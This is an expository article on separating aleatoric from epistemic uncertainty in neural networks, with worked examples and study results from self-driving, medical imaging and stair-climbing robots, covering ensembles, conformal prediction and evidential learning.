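More data of the same kind does not help if the world has changed. Suppose that after the first 10,000 observations, the city makes pedestrians wait longer at the crossing, and the probability of stepping out early rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The old estimate is now wrong by more than 30 times its standard deviation. If the engineers add the next 1,000 observations to the old ones, the estimate rises only to 0.11, and its standard deviation is still 0.003. The standard deviation does not reflect the error because its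 formula assumes that the probability never changes.

Many motion prediction models are built on a similar assumption, that data on the road will follow the same distribution as their training data, which rarely holds in practice, according to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. The distribution also changes as a taxi service grows. In October 2026, Waymo announced that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would start carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas, and then in many more cities. A new vehicle may have its sensors in different positions, and a new city may have unfamiliar signs and driving habits. Xu and colleagues put some cities only in their test set so that researchers can check how well a model performs in new places.

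Crash statistics don't yet show how much harder a new city is for self-driving cars. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 4 percent above it in Austin. But the Austin sample was small, and the comparison depends on how well people drive in each city.

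A car can also get itself into unfamiliar situations. When Naumann and colleagues let their networks drive in a simulator, the distance the car travelled before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre, even though the error on recorded drives kept falling. They attribute this partly to the car reaching states that were not in its training data. For example, once it has drifted out of its lane, it has to steer back, and recordings of people driving normally contain few examples of that. They suggest training on such recoveries. However, they tested only two motorway scenarios, and the simulated images may have differed from real ones in ways that affected the results.

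The other problem is a model that is too simple for its task. Suppose pedestrians at the crossing step out early 5 percent of the time in dry weather and 30 percent of the time in rain, and it rains during a fifth of the observations, so the overall rate is 10 percent. The engineers recorded the weather, but their model has only one probability for all conditions. After 10,000 observations, its estimate is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.003. That estimate is wrong in both kinds of weather, and an ensemble of such models would give the same wrong estimate.

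The simple model also counts some epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. It gives an aleatoric variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. With separate probabilities for dry and wet weather, the average variance is 0.08. A better model could remove the difference of 0.01 using the same data.

Something similar happened in the NVIDIA experiment. Naumann and colleagues suspected that their network was too small, so they replaced its image encoder of 11.2 million parameters with one of 24.3 million. The larger network needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the error that the smaller one reached with 8,192, or 63 percent less. For lane changes, it needed 78 percent less. The smaller network had therefore missed patterns in its data, and at least some of the apparent floor in its error was probably due to the network.

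### When the estimate is low but the ignorance is not

In the crossing examples, the estimated epistemic uncertainty was close to zero while the prediction was badly wrong. The size of a network may also lower the estimate. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, begins with a simple argument about averaging. Take 24 networks, divide them into two groups of 12, average the predictions within each group and compare only the two averages. They will usually be much closer together than the individual predictions, because many of the differences cancel out. If the networks' predictions vary independently, the variance of a group's average is one twelfth of the variance of a single network's prediction. As the groups grow, the averages all approach the same value. But the individual networks still disagree:

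disagreement among all the networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

Averaging moves disagreement from the first term on the right to the second. Someone who compares only the groups would conclude that epistemic uncertainty had vanished, even though no network had learned anything.

Kirsch hypothesizes that one large network behaves like one of these groups. It combines the outputs of many internal units, which may have much the same effect as averaging many smaller models. An ensemble of large networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members could agree on inputs that none of them has learned to handle. This particularly matters with large datasets because engineers usually enlarge the network along with the data. Baniodeh and colleagues estimate that the best use of ten times the computing power is a model about 4.3 times as large and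 a dataset about 2.8 times as large. Estimated epistemic uncertainty could fall both because the models have learned more and because they are bigger.

To test the averaging argument, Kirsch used 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles. (The results caption calls them ResNet-50, but the text and appendix say Wide-ResNet-28-1.) Kirsch divided them into groups of 1 to 12 and gave them pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, collapsed towards zero. Some of the fall must come from having fewer groups to compare. But in a smaller experiment with a noisy sine curve, Kirsch kept the number of groups at ten, and the uncertainty still fell as the groups grew, even far from the training data.

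The effect on detecting unfamiliar inputs was mixed. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, detection became modestly worse as the groups grew, though Kirsch argues that the loss was as large as the gap between the best methods and basic ones. In another experiment, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with wider networks in each successive ensemble, and used images of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Kirsch measured detection by AUC, here the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one.

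| Width of the networks | Average gap in mutual information | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.188 | 0.824 |
| 8× | 0.144 | 0.842 |
| 128× | 0.100 | 0.848 |

The gap between unfamiliar and familiar images almost halved, yet detection improved slightly. It could improve because AUC depends only on how the images rank, not on how far apart their scores are. But all the scores fell, so an engineer would have to choose a new alarm threshold, as with Kendall and Gal's retrained network. Total uncertainty, measured by entropy, detected the clothing slightly better than mutual information at every width.

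Kirsch then tried to recover the hidden disagreement from one wide MNIST network by training ten masks, each of which kept a different subset of the weights and so produced a smaller network. Together, the ten smaller networks recovered most of the mutual information of a real ensemble of wide networks. But with entropy as the score, they were worse than the original network alone at detecting unfamiliar images.

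Kirsch tried a shortcut for large image classifiers, which often average information from different parts of a picture just before choosing a class. Kirsch removed this averaging step and treated the prediction for each part as a member of an ensemble. In some of the networks, this made it easier to identify the predictions most likely to be wrong, but calibration was worse, and correcting it removed much of the advantage. The predictions may also disagree because the parts show different things, such as a dog and the lawn behind it, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the network lacks knowledge. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising" and says that they don't prove that internal averaging causes the collapse in wide networks.

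### The two shares in trajectory prediction

Trajectory prediction, which forecasts where other road users will go, is a good test of whether aleatoric uncertainty dominates in practice. *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look et al., 2024) gives the example of a car at a T-junction that is equally likely to turn left or right. More recordings of such junctions would not reveal which way this driver intends to turn.

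Distelzweig and colleagues combined three different prediction models and tested them on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. They split the uncertainty using entropy and mutual information and measured how strongly each part correlated with the prediction error. The correlation was 0.36 for aleatoric uncertainty, 0.28 for epistemic and 0.38 for the total. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore predicted ordinary errors better than epistemic uncertainty did, and combining the two helped only a little.

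They do not express the two parts as percentages, which would mean little with this method. For a continuous quantity such as position, entropy depends on the units, so switching from metres to centimetres would change the aleatoric part but not the epistemic part. With three models, the epistemic part (the mutual information) also cannot exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, however strange the scene.

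Variances do not have the problem with units. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, used them to split the uncertainty in predictions of motorway traffic up to five seconds ahead. They report that aleatoric uncertainty contributes significantly to the total and grows with the length of the forecast, but they do not give its share either. Their tests of prediction regions give a better idea of its importance. Each region was supposed to contain the vehicle's true position 95 percent of the time:

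| Uncertainty used to draw the region | Method | True positions inside |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic only | Ensemble of identical designs | 25.2% |
| Epistemic only | Ensemble of varied designs | 42.4% |
| Both | Ensemble of varied designs | 62.0% |
| Both | Monte Carlo dropout | 67.5% |

Disagreement between networks accounts for only part of the error. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same shape as the predicted regions, the 25.2 and 42.4 percent figures imply that the real error variance was roughly ten and five times the epistemic estimate, respectively. But it was also about three times the estimate that included both kinds of uncertainty. The missing variance could be noise that the networks did not predict or ignorance that their disagreement did not reflect, so these figures do not give a reliable aleatoric share.

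Chugh and Dorn corrected the regions with conformal prediction, which enlarges them by a factor calculated from separate test cases. The regions then contained the true position slightly more than 95 percent of the time. The correction assumes that new scenes resemble the test cases. All the data came from six places on German motorways, so the correction would not guarantee the same reliability in a city.

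Aleatoric uncertainty probably dominates in ordinary traffic, although neither experiment measured its share cleanly. On unfamiliar inputs, epistemic uncertainty was the more useful signal. Distelzweig and colleagues altered the nuScenes scenes by reversing or shuffling a vehicle's past movements, deleting three quarters of the lanes, or blanking out half of every vehicle's history. Both kinds of uncertainty rose, but epistemic uncertainty separated the altered scenes from the originals more clearly. For every alteration except the blanked-out history, its median on the altered scenes was higher than its value on at least three quarters of the originals. The blanked-out history is also the alteration most like a brief sensor failure.

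## Which uncertainty matters when data are scarce?

With only a few dozen training examples, even an ordinary input may be unlike anything in the training set, which is why Kendall and Gal recommended modelling epistemic uncertainty for small datasets. Many models fit so few examples, and the data cannot show which is right, so the choice among them depends on the prior or, in an ordinary neural network, on assumptions built into its design and training settings.

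Linear regression shows how much the prior can matter. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the average epistemic variance of a model that adds up k uncorrelated features, each with its own weight:

epistemic variance = k / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

Here σ₀² is the prior variance of each weight, σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of training examples. Suppose there are 10 features and the noise variance is 4. Two engineers use the same data but different priors, one broad (σ₀² = 1) and one narrow (σ₀² = 0.25):

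| Training examples | Epistemic variance, broad prior | Share of total | Epistemic variance, narrow prior | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 71% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 4 | 5 | 56% | 2 | 33% |
| 40 | 0.91 | 19% | 0.71 | 15% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 2% | 0.10 | 2% |

With only four examples, the choice of prior determines whether epistemic uncertainty is more or less than half of the total, whereas with 400 it hardly matters. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) warns that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the noise model are well specified, and engineers with a small dataset have little chance to check either.

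Ensembles have no explicit prior, but their random starting weights can play the same role. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analysed ensembles of linear models with more weights than data points, so that infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Training changes each model's weights only as much as it must to fit the data, so the rest of the random start still affects the model's predictions. Doubling the scale of the starting weights therefore quadruples the ensemble's variance on the same data. The variance is correct only if the starting weights have the same spread as the true prior. Simulations with 60 weights and 20 data points matched the paper's variance formula with a median error of 1.9 percent. The exact formula does not carry over to neural networks, which are not linear.

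### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Epistemic uncertainty should be highest before training and fall as data arrive, whatever the prior. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that the usual estimates can rise instead. They trained ensembles of ten ResNet18 image-recognition networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and used mutual information on test images to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The estimate rose as they added data up to about 1,000 training images and then fell, so an ensemble trained on very few images could have lower estimated epistemic uncertainty than one trained on more.

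The estimates from small training sets were also uninformative, because epistemic uncertainty was much the same for images that the ensemble misclassified as for those it classified correctly. With plenty of data, it was clearly higher for the misclassified images.

Fellaji and Pennerath also varied the size of the network. They tested both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. On CIFAR-10, the hole was a dip in estimated epistemic uncertainty for large networks trained on few data, where it should have been highest. On MNIST's handwritten digits, more data lowered the estimate, but so did a larger network, much as Kirsch later found.

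The hole is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. When Fellaji and Pennerath used it to tell CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers, the AUC for large networks trained on little data fell below 0.5, which is worse than chance. The unfamiliar house numbers tended to get lower epistemic uncertainty than the familiar pictures. The AUC also fell below 0.5 for small networks trained on a lot of data, which the hole does not explain. For networks trained on MNIST, pictures of clothing had higher average uncertainty than digits at every size. The larger networks were, if anything, more accurate, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

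A simple case suggests how the hole arises. A network that has learned almost nothing may give each of ten classes a probability near 0.1. If ten networks all do this, the usual split counts nearly all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even though it comes from ignorance. Fellaji and colleagues likewise attribute the hole to a lack of diversity among the networks, which with few data mostly reflects the prior or the penalties used in training. The hole was especially visible with label smoothing, which pushes every network towards more even probabilities. The researchers also proved that with exact Bayesian inference, mutual information falls on average as independent examples arrive, and they concluded that the hole comes from the approximations rather than the measure itself.

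Their remedy is to make the networks disagree on purpose. Each of the ten networks slightly favours a different class, as if its training data included one false example of that class for every 20 real ones. They tested this on small classifiers, averaging over many sizes of network and training set:

| Training data | More data lowered the estimate, ordinary ensemble | More data lowered the estimate, conflicting ensemble | AUC for unfamiliar images, ordinary | AUC for unfamiliar images, conflicting |
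|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% of steps | 100% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| SVHN | 88% | 97% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 42% | 98% | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The estimates now fall as they should, but the method was designed to make them fall. Detection is the harder test, and it improved clearly on only one dataset. The added disagreement also never quite disappears, because the false examples grow in proportion to the real ones. Even with unlimited data, each network would give its favoured class a probability of nearly 5 percent when the answer is plainly another class.

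In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) partly explain the effect of network size. Suppose four of five networks are certain that a picture shows a cat, and the fifth gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. The decomposition gives 0.09 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.05 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues show that, for an ensemble of a given size, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part whenever the total is low enough. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in this range. In the experiments, the epistemic share dropped to about 20 percent for the largest networks. Adding networks to the ensemble raised that share but required more computation. The experiments did not vary the amount of training data, so they are better evidence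 about large networks than about small datasets.

Not every method has the hole. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) introduces MoDEX, a classifier whose epistemic estimate fell as its CIFAR-10 training set grew. A sound epistemic estimate must fall as data are added, but the fall doesn't show that the estimate is the right size.

### Noise is hard to estimate too

A small dataset also makes it difficult to learn how noisy the data are. Suppose engineers measure the same distance n times with a sensor whose errors follow a bell curve, and estimate the noise variance from the spread of the measurements. The relative standard error of that estimate is:

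√(2 / (n − 1))

This is 47 percent with 10 measurements, 14 percent with 100 and 4.5 percent with 1,000. As at the pedestrian crossing, only similar cases count towards n, so engineers can learn little about the noise in fog from a dataset of 1,000 images that includes only ten foggy ones.

Overfitting also biases the noise estimate downward. In linear regression with k weights and n data points, the mean squared error on the training data is, on average, (1 − k/n) times the true noise variance. With 10 weights and 20 data points, the estimated variance is therefore half the true value on average. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sum of squared errors by n − k instead of n, but neural networks have no equally simple correction. Underestimating the noise also makes the estimate of epistemic uncertainty too small. In the regression formula above, a smaller σ² gives the data more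 influence, so the model becomes too confident about its weights.

Something like this may have happened in a study of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. In *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026) trained four models to predict side effects, survival and tumour control, then retrained them on more and more patients. Total uncertainty, measured by entropy, stayed level or rose slightly as the training set grew. They suspect that the models underestimated the noise when there were few patients, and that noise greatly outweighed epistemic uncertainty.

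If they are right, epistemic uncertainty is not necessarily the larger part when the dataset is small. Two patients with similar scans and the same treatment may have different outcomes for reasons that scans don't capture. When outcomes are this noisy, aleatoric uncertainty can dominate even for a model trained on only a few hundred patients.

### Borrowing knowledge from elsewhere

Engineers who can't collect more data can bring in knowledge from outside the dataset. One way is a Gaussian process, which puts a prior directly on the function to be learned. A formula called a kernel sets how strongly the outputs for two inputs should be correlated. With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and a single training point, the epistemic variance at a new point is:

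1 − c² / 1.1

where c is the correlation that the kernel assigns to the two points. At the training point itself, c is 1 and the variance is 0.09. Far away, c is nearly 0 and the variance returns to 1, as it should where there are no data.

But the kernel determines what counts as far away. A common choice is c = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the points and ℓ is a length scale. At a distance of 2, the epistemic variance is 0.98 if ℓ is 1 and 0.67 if ℓ is 2, and one data point is not enough to tell which length scale is right. Fitting the kernel's settings to the data can also make the model too certain far from that data. In a comparison of binary classifiers, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), the Gaussian process became less uncertain about points far from the training data as the training set grew, because the fitted prior variance shrank. The neural networks did no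 better, since nearly all of them had uncertainties of about zero far from the data.

Gaussian processes can still estimate uncertainty more realistically than an ensemble. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied neural networks that learn from connected data, such as readings from linked sensors. The members of an ensemble made nearly the same predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew. On one dataset, PEMS, a Gaussian process had much more epistemic uncertainty and gave better probabilities than the ensemble.

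An informative prior draws on earlier studies or expert knowledge. The uniform prior for the pedestrian crossing carried the weight of only two imaginary pedestrians, whereas a prior based on other crossings might carry the weight of 20. The stronger prior helps if the crossings are alike, but if they aren't, the local data outweigh it only after more than 20 real pedestrians. For rare breast cancers, *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers* recommends choosing medically plausible features before training, limiting their number and using penalised or Bayesian models where appropriate. Otherwise, with thousands of possible features and few patients, a model can learn quirks of the dataset and look more accurate than it is.

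Fine-tuning continues training a network on a small dataset after it has trained on a large general one. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2, a pretrained image network, on between about 138 and 137,593 chest X-rays. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the spread across 30 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. More training data lowered the spread at every stage of training, with no sign of a hole.

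Pretraining may have helped, but it does not reliably solve the problem. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Fellaji and colleagues, the classifiers used features from a pretrained network, and adding data still raised the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty estimate more often than it lowered it. Hauke and colleagues also used the standard deviation instead of mutual information, and fine-tuned the whole network. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a language model's uncertainty stayed completely flat as it was fine-tuned on larger sets of question pairs. Those sets were tiny compared with the pretraining data. Models fine-tuned from the same network also inherit the same gaps, so disagreement among them may not reveal those gaps.

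### Choosing which examples to label

Unlabelled data are often plentiful even when labels are scarce. A hospital may have thousands of scans but only enough specialist time to label a hundred. In active learning, engineers use the current model to choose which examples an expert should label next. Epistemic uncertainty is the natural criterion for this choice, and it worked well on the toy problems that Depeweg and colleagues tested.

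The hole in epistemic uncertainty makes it riskier to choose examples by this measure at the start, when the choice matters most. Fellaji and colleagues describe a system that discards an unlabelled example because its epistemic uncertainty is below a threshold. If the estimate later rises above the threshold as the training set grows, the system has discarded an example that it would now select for labelling.

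Collecting more examples of the usual kind may not help either. Young gives an example with two groups of inputs. All the training data come from the first group, where the labels are coin tosses. In the second group, either 90 percent of the labels are positive or 90 percent are negative, and no amount of data from the first group would show which. Ten labels from the second group would remove more than 98 percent of the epistemic uncertainty. If one ordinary example in 10,000 came from the second group, labeling 7,800 examples chosen at random would still leave at least a quarter of the uncertainty.

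An ensemble might not reveal the gap. The true epistemic uncertainty about the second group is 0.53 bits, but the estimate from eight networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. By then every network predicted 50 percent, so their predictions no longer differed. This result applies to networks trained across many simulated versions of a problem, and most ensembles are not trained that way. It is still sensible for engineers to list the kinds of input missing from their data, such as scans of children or scans from another manufacturer's machine, and to label some of each before using a model's uncertainty to choose what else to label.

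### Conformal prediction and the 99-point limit

Conformal prediction, which Chugh and Dorn used to correct their motorway forecasts, turns a model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage. It needs no prior and works with any model. Engineers set aside n labelled examples not used in training and calculate the size of the model's error on each. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is the desired coverage times (n + 1), rounded up.

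The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the n calibration examples. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the errors are ranked together, so the chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error is at least k/(n + 1).

For 99 percent coverage with 99 calibration examples, k is 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the interval uses the largest error. With 98 examples, k is 0.99 × 99 = 98.01, which rounds up to 99. There is no 99th error, so only an infinite interval guarantees 99 percent coverage. A finite interval needs at least 19 examples for 95 percent coverage and 9 for 90 percent.

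Ninety-nine calibration examples are just enough for intervals with 99 percent coverage. The width of every interval then depends on the largest error among those examples, so a single mislabelled case could make them all too wide to be useful. The 99 percent is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. About one in 20 sets of 99 examples will give intervals that cover less than 97 percent of new cases.

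Coverage, like calibration, is an average over cases. Heiss and colleagues extend their warning about calibration to conformal methods, whose intervals can still be too narrow for unusual patients. A separate 99 percent guarantee for a rare subtype would need at least 99 calibration cases of that subtype, all kept out of training.

### Brain tumours with 254 tissue samples

*Spatially identifying regions of tumor recurrence in patients with suspected recurrent glioma* (Ellison, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of this size. Glioma is a brain tumour that often returns after treatment, but damage from the treatment can look like new tumour on a scan. Specialists reading standard MRI scans tell the two apart with at most 66 percent accuracy.

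The researchers collected 254 tissue samples from 135 patients during surgery and recorded where in the brain each sample came from. A pathologist identified 179 as recurrent tumour and 75 as other tissue. The models predicted each sample's type from several kinds of MRI, averaged over a 10-millimetre cube around its location. The researchers trained ensembles of 20 models on different subsets of the patients and repeated the test 20 times, never putting the same patient in both training and test data. The best combination of models reached an AUC of 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A Gaussian process alone reached 0.70, which was not significantly worse.

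They then checked whether uncertainty was higher when the predictions were wrong. For recurrent tumour, higher aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty and higher variance among the models were all significantly associated with failures, with p-values from 0.002 to 0.005. These results give no reason to prefer epistemic uncertainty to the others.

For the other tissue, the scarcer class, none of the four was significantly associated with failures. Epistemic uncertainty even tended to be lower when the models were wrong (p = 0.067). Ellison and colleagues suggest that there were too few samples of this class for the models to recognise unfamiliar ones. Their training method may also have contributed. It balanced the classes by creating artificial samples between the real ones, which can make models agree more without adding new patients.

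Total uncertainty was also the safer choice in the radiotherapy study by MacRae and colleagues, which had 1,205 patients for side effects and 340 for survival and tumour control. Entropy and variance tracked errors most consistently, while mutual information was unstable. MacRae and colleagues explain that mutual information is a small difference between two entropies, so random variation between runs can obscure it. With Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble, discarding the most uncertain half of the predictions about swallowing problems raised accuracy from 0.8 to over 0.9. A clinic could have a doctor review that half without knowing which kind of uncertainty was involved.

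The best measure may differ from one task to another. *CUPID* (2026), which presents a method for estimating both kinds of uncertainty with a single model, found that aleatoric uncertainty was best at flagging errors in glaucoma images and epistemic uncertainty was best for skin lesions. Engineers can compare the measures on their own validation data, but a small dataset makes that comparison unreliable. MacRae and colleagues, for example, had 85 validation patients for their survival model, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the ensemble's AUC ran from 0.61 to 0.85.

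## Can a vehicle estimate epistemic uncertainty fast enough?

In 2017, a vehicle usually could not estimate epistemic uncertainty fast enough. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process one image on an NVIDIA Titan X, a graphics card of the time. Estimating epistemic uncertainty with 50 dropout runs in sequence often took about 50 times as long, or 7.5 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 4.5 metres in 150 milliseconds and 225 metres in 7.5 seconds. Learning to predict the noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) added almost nothing to the 150 milliseconds.

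This argument is about computing time, not about which uncertainty is more useful to a driver. Several methods now estimate epistemic uncertainty in little more time than one run of the model takes, but it is harder to make those estimates rise when an input is unlike the training data.

### Repeating only part of the network

Kendall and Gal's slowdown came partly from their choice of network. It was a DenseNet, with dropout after every convolutional layer, so every sample required a new run of the whole network. The graphics card also had too little memory to process many samples side by side. They noted that sampling is much cheaper in a network like ResNet, where only the last few layers contain dropout. The earlier layers give the same result every time, so the computer can run them once and repeat only the rest:

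time = time for the shared layers + number of samples × time for the repeated layers

Suppose the last layers take 2 percent of the 150 milliseconds, or 3 milliseconds. Fifty samples then take 147 + 50 × 3 = 297 milliseconds instead of 7.5 seconds.

A shallow ensemble saves time in the same way, by sharing one network among several output heads, which are small final sections that each make their own prediction. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared it with 18 other methods. The table assumes that each head also takes 3 milliseconds and that everything runs in sequence.

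| Method | Time per image | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 150 ms | 4.5 m |
| Five output heads on a shared network | 162 ms | 4.9 m |
| 50 dropout samples of the last layers | 297 ms | 8.9 m |
| Five separate networks | 750 ms | 22.5 m |
| 50 dropout samples of the whole network | 7,500 ms | 225 m |

Another option is the last-layer Laplace approximation. After ordinary training, engineers measure how sharply the loss rises when they move the last layer's weights away from their trained values. The less the loss rises when a weight moves, the more uncertain that weight is. This gives a bell curve over the last layer's weights, and drawing samples from it takes little computation.

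All these shortcuts ignore uncertainty about the shared layers. If those layers give a kangaroo nearly the same internal features as a deer, every head receives those features, and the heads will probably agree. Five separate networks might each have processed the kangaroo differently.

### Measuring the distance from the training data

A single-pass method can also measure how far an input is from the training data, without comparing the predictions of several models. Distances between raw pixels are a poor measure, because two pictures of the same street can differ in almost every pixel. Engineers therefore use the features from a late layer of the network, a list of numbers z that summarises the image.

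The Mahalanobis method works in three steps. After training, engineers run the training images through the network and record the features. They then calculate the average features μ of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. For a new image, the computer finds the distance to each class average and keeps the smallest:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

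The matrix matters because some features vary more than others. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 among pedestrians, another has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. An image that differs from the pedestrian mean by 1 in only the first feature is at a distance of 1, which is ordinary, while an image that differs by 1 in only the second is at a distance of 10 and very unlike any pedestrian in the training set.

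The calculation is quick, but the version in the benchmark also alters each image slightly to make familiar and unfamiliar ones easier to separate. This requires a backward pass through the network and then another run, so it needs more computation than a single pass.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, or DDU, also fits bell curves to the features, but it is designed to keep the network from giving a kangaroo and a deer nearly the same features. It uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the distances between inputs. In a network with skip connections, this can also limit how much the layers shrink those distances. A layer with a skip connection outputs x + g(x), its input plus a learned change. If g multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most c, with c below 1, the layer leaves them at least (1 − c) times as far apart as they were.

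That guarantee is weak in a deep network. With c = 0.5, ten layers could in the worst case shrink a distance to about a thousandth of the original. The network also learned its features to separate the training classes, so they may omit whatever makes a new object unusual.

### Evidential learning

In evidential learning, one network predicts both an answer and how much evidence supports it. For a choice between two classes, it outputs two amounts of evidence, a and b. These play the same role as the counts of pedestrians at the crossing, where the engineers started from a uniform prior:

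probability of the first class = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

epistemic share of the variance = 1 / (a + b + 3)

If the evidence is 0 for both "pedestrian" and "signpost", each has a probability of one half, and 33 percent of the uncertainty is epistemic. If the evidence is 50 for each, the probabilities are the same, but the epistemic share is 1 percent. Each output takes only one run. The first would suit a strange object in clear weather, and the second a blurred grey shape in a familiar kind of fog.

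The engineers at the crossing had counted real pedestrians, but an evidential network has to predict its counts. The training set has no labels for these counts, since it gives each image's class but not the number of similar images the network has learned from.

For quantities such as position, the formulas in *ELLIPSE*, by Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026), show how serious this gap is. Their system guides a robot up and down stairs by predicting waypoints, the positions it should pass through next. The network outputs a spread Ψ and a number κ that acts like a count of observations. Under the usual definitions, the epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by κ. But training only rewards the network for giving high probability to the true waypoint, and in one dimension, with the other outputs held fixed, that probability depends on Ψ and κ only through this product:

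Ψ × (1 + κ) / κ

With Ψ = 1 and κ = 1, the product is 2, and half of the variance is epistemic. With Ψ = 1.98 and κ = 100, the product is still 2, but only 1 percent of the variance is epistemic. Both settings fit the data equally well, so the data can't show which split is right. Engineers have to add a constraint or penalty to choose between them.

Dong and colleagues cite a related objection from earlier work, that evidential uncertainty may behave more like a record of the network's usual errors than a real estimate of uncertainty. The network learns its uncertainty from the size of its errors on training data. On an unfamiliar input, the prediction can be badly wrong while the uncertainty stays low, because nothing in training linked that kind of input to large errors. Their own network's uncertainty matched its errors on the training staircases, but the network was overconfident on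 new ones.

They responded by training the network on more of the situations it will meet. They used recorded lidar scans to construct what the robot would have detected from up to 20 centimetres to the side and turned by up to 30 degrees, and paired each view with waypoints leading back to the recorded path. They then used held-out data to correct the remaining overconfidence. For example, if a region that should contain 97 percent of the true waypoints contains only 90 percent, the corrected system uses that region when it needs 90 percent coverage.

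They trained on 21 staircases, used two others for this correction and tested on two more. They aimed for regions that contained the true waypoint 90 percent of the time. In the zigzag runs, a person steered the robot aggressively to move it off its usual path. The figures are averages over the five waypoints in each prediction.

| Simulated viewpoints used in | Own runs: waypoints inside | Own runs: average area | Zigzag runs: waypoints inside | Zigzag runs: average area |
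|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither training nor correction | 59% | 0.31 m² | 67% | 0.32 m² |
| Correction only | 82% | 0.71 m² | 89% | 0.74 m² |
| Training and correction | 90% | 0.47 m² | 92% | 0.46 m² |

Training with simulated viewpoints reduced the number of times a person had to intervene on the four test staircases from eight to one. In that comparison, the planner did not use the uncertainty estimates, so the improvement came from better waypoints. When the planner did use them, the robot trained without simulated viewpoints still ran into obstacles because its wrong predictions had low uncertainty.

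But this reply covers only departures that engineers can anticipate. The robot's engineers knew that it would drift sideways and turn too far, and they could simulate both. A car's engineers can likewise simulate a car drifting out of its lane, but they can't simulate an object that nobody has thought of. The correction also assumes that errors on the calibration staircases are about as large as those in use.

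Dong and colleagues' planner does not need to know how much of the uncertainty is epistemic, because they correct and use the whole predicted distribution. They chose evidential learning over ensembles to avoid the time that several runs would take, but did not test an ensemble. Their network makes more than ten predictions a second on a small onboard computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. A larger network that also used three cameras made about four, and the researchers suspect that this delay contributed to its eight interventions.

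### A test of 19 methods

Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well such methods work under equal conditions. They rebuilt all 19 and compared 18 of them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They left out the other, also a distance method, because it had memory and stability problems on such a large dataset. Each method started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and trained for 50 passes through the data. The researchers chose each method's settings on validation data, then repeated the training with five random seeds. The work took the equivalent of one and a half years of computing on a single graphics card.

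Many of the methods produce a distribution of predictions, which has to become one number before it can trigger an alarm. Mucsányi and colleagues tried 14 formulas for this and reported each method's results with the formula that worked best. This keeps a bad formula from making a good method look bad, but it also makes the results somewhat optimistic, since an engineer wouldn't know in advance which formula is best for an unfamiliar input.

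To test epistemic uncertainty, the researchers mixed equal numbers of ordinary and artificially corrupted photographs. They used corruption of severity level two, which reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by 27 percent. A good method should give the corrupted photographs higher uncertainty, and AUC measures how well it does so.

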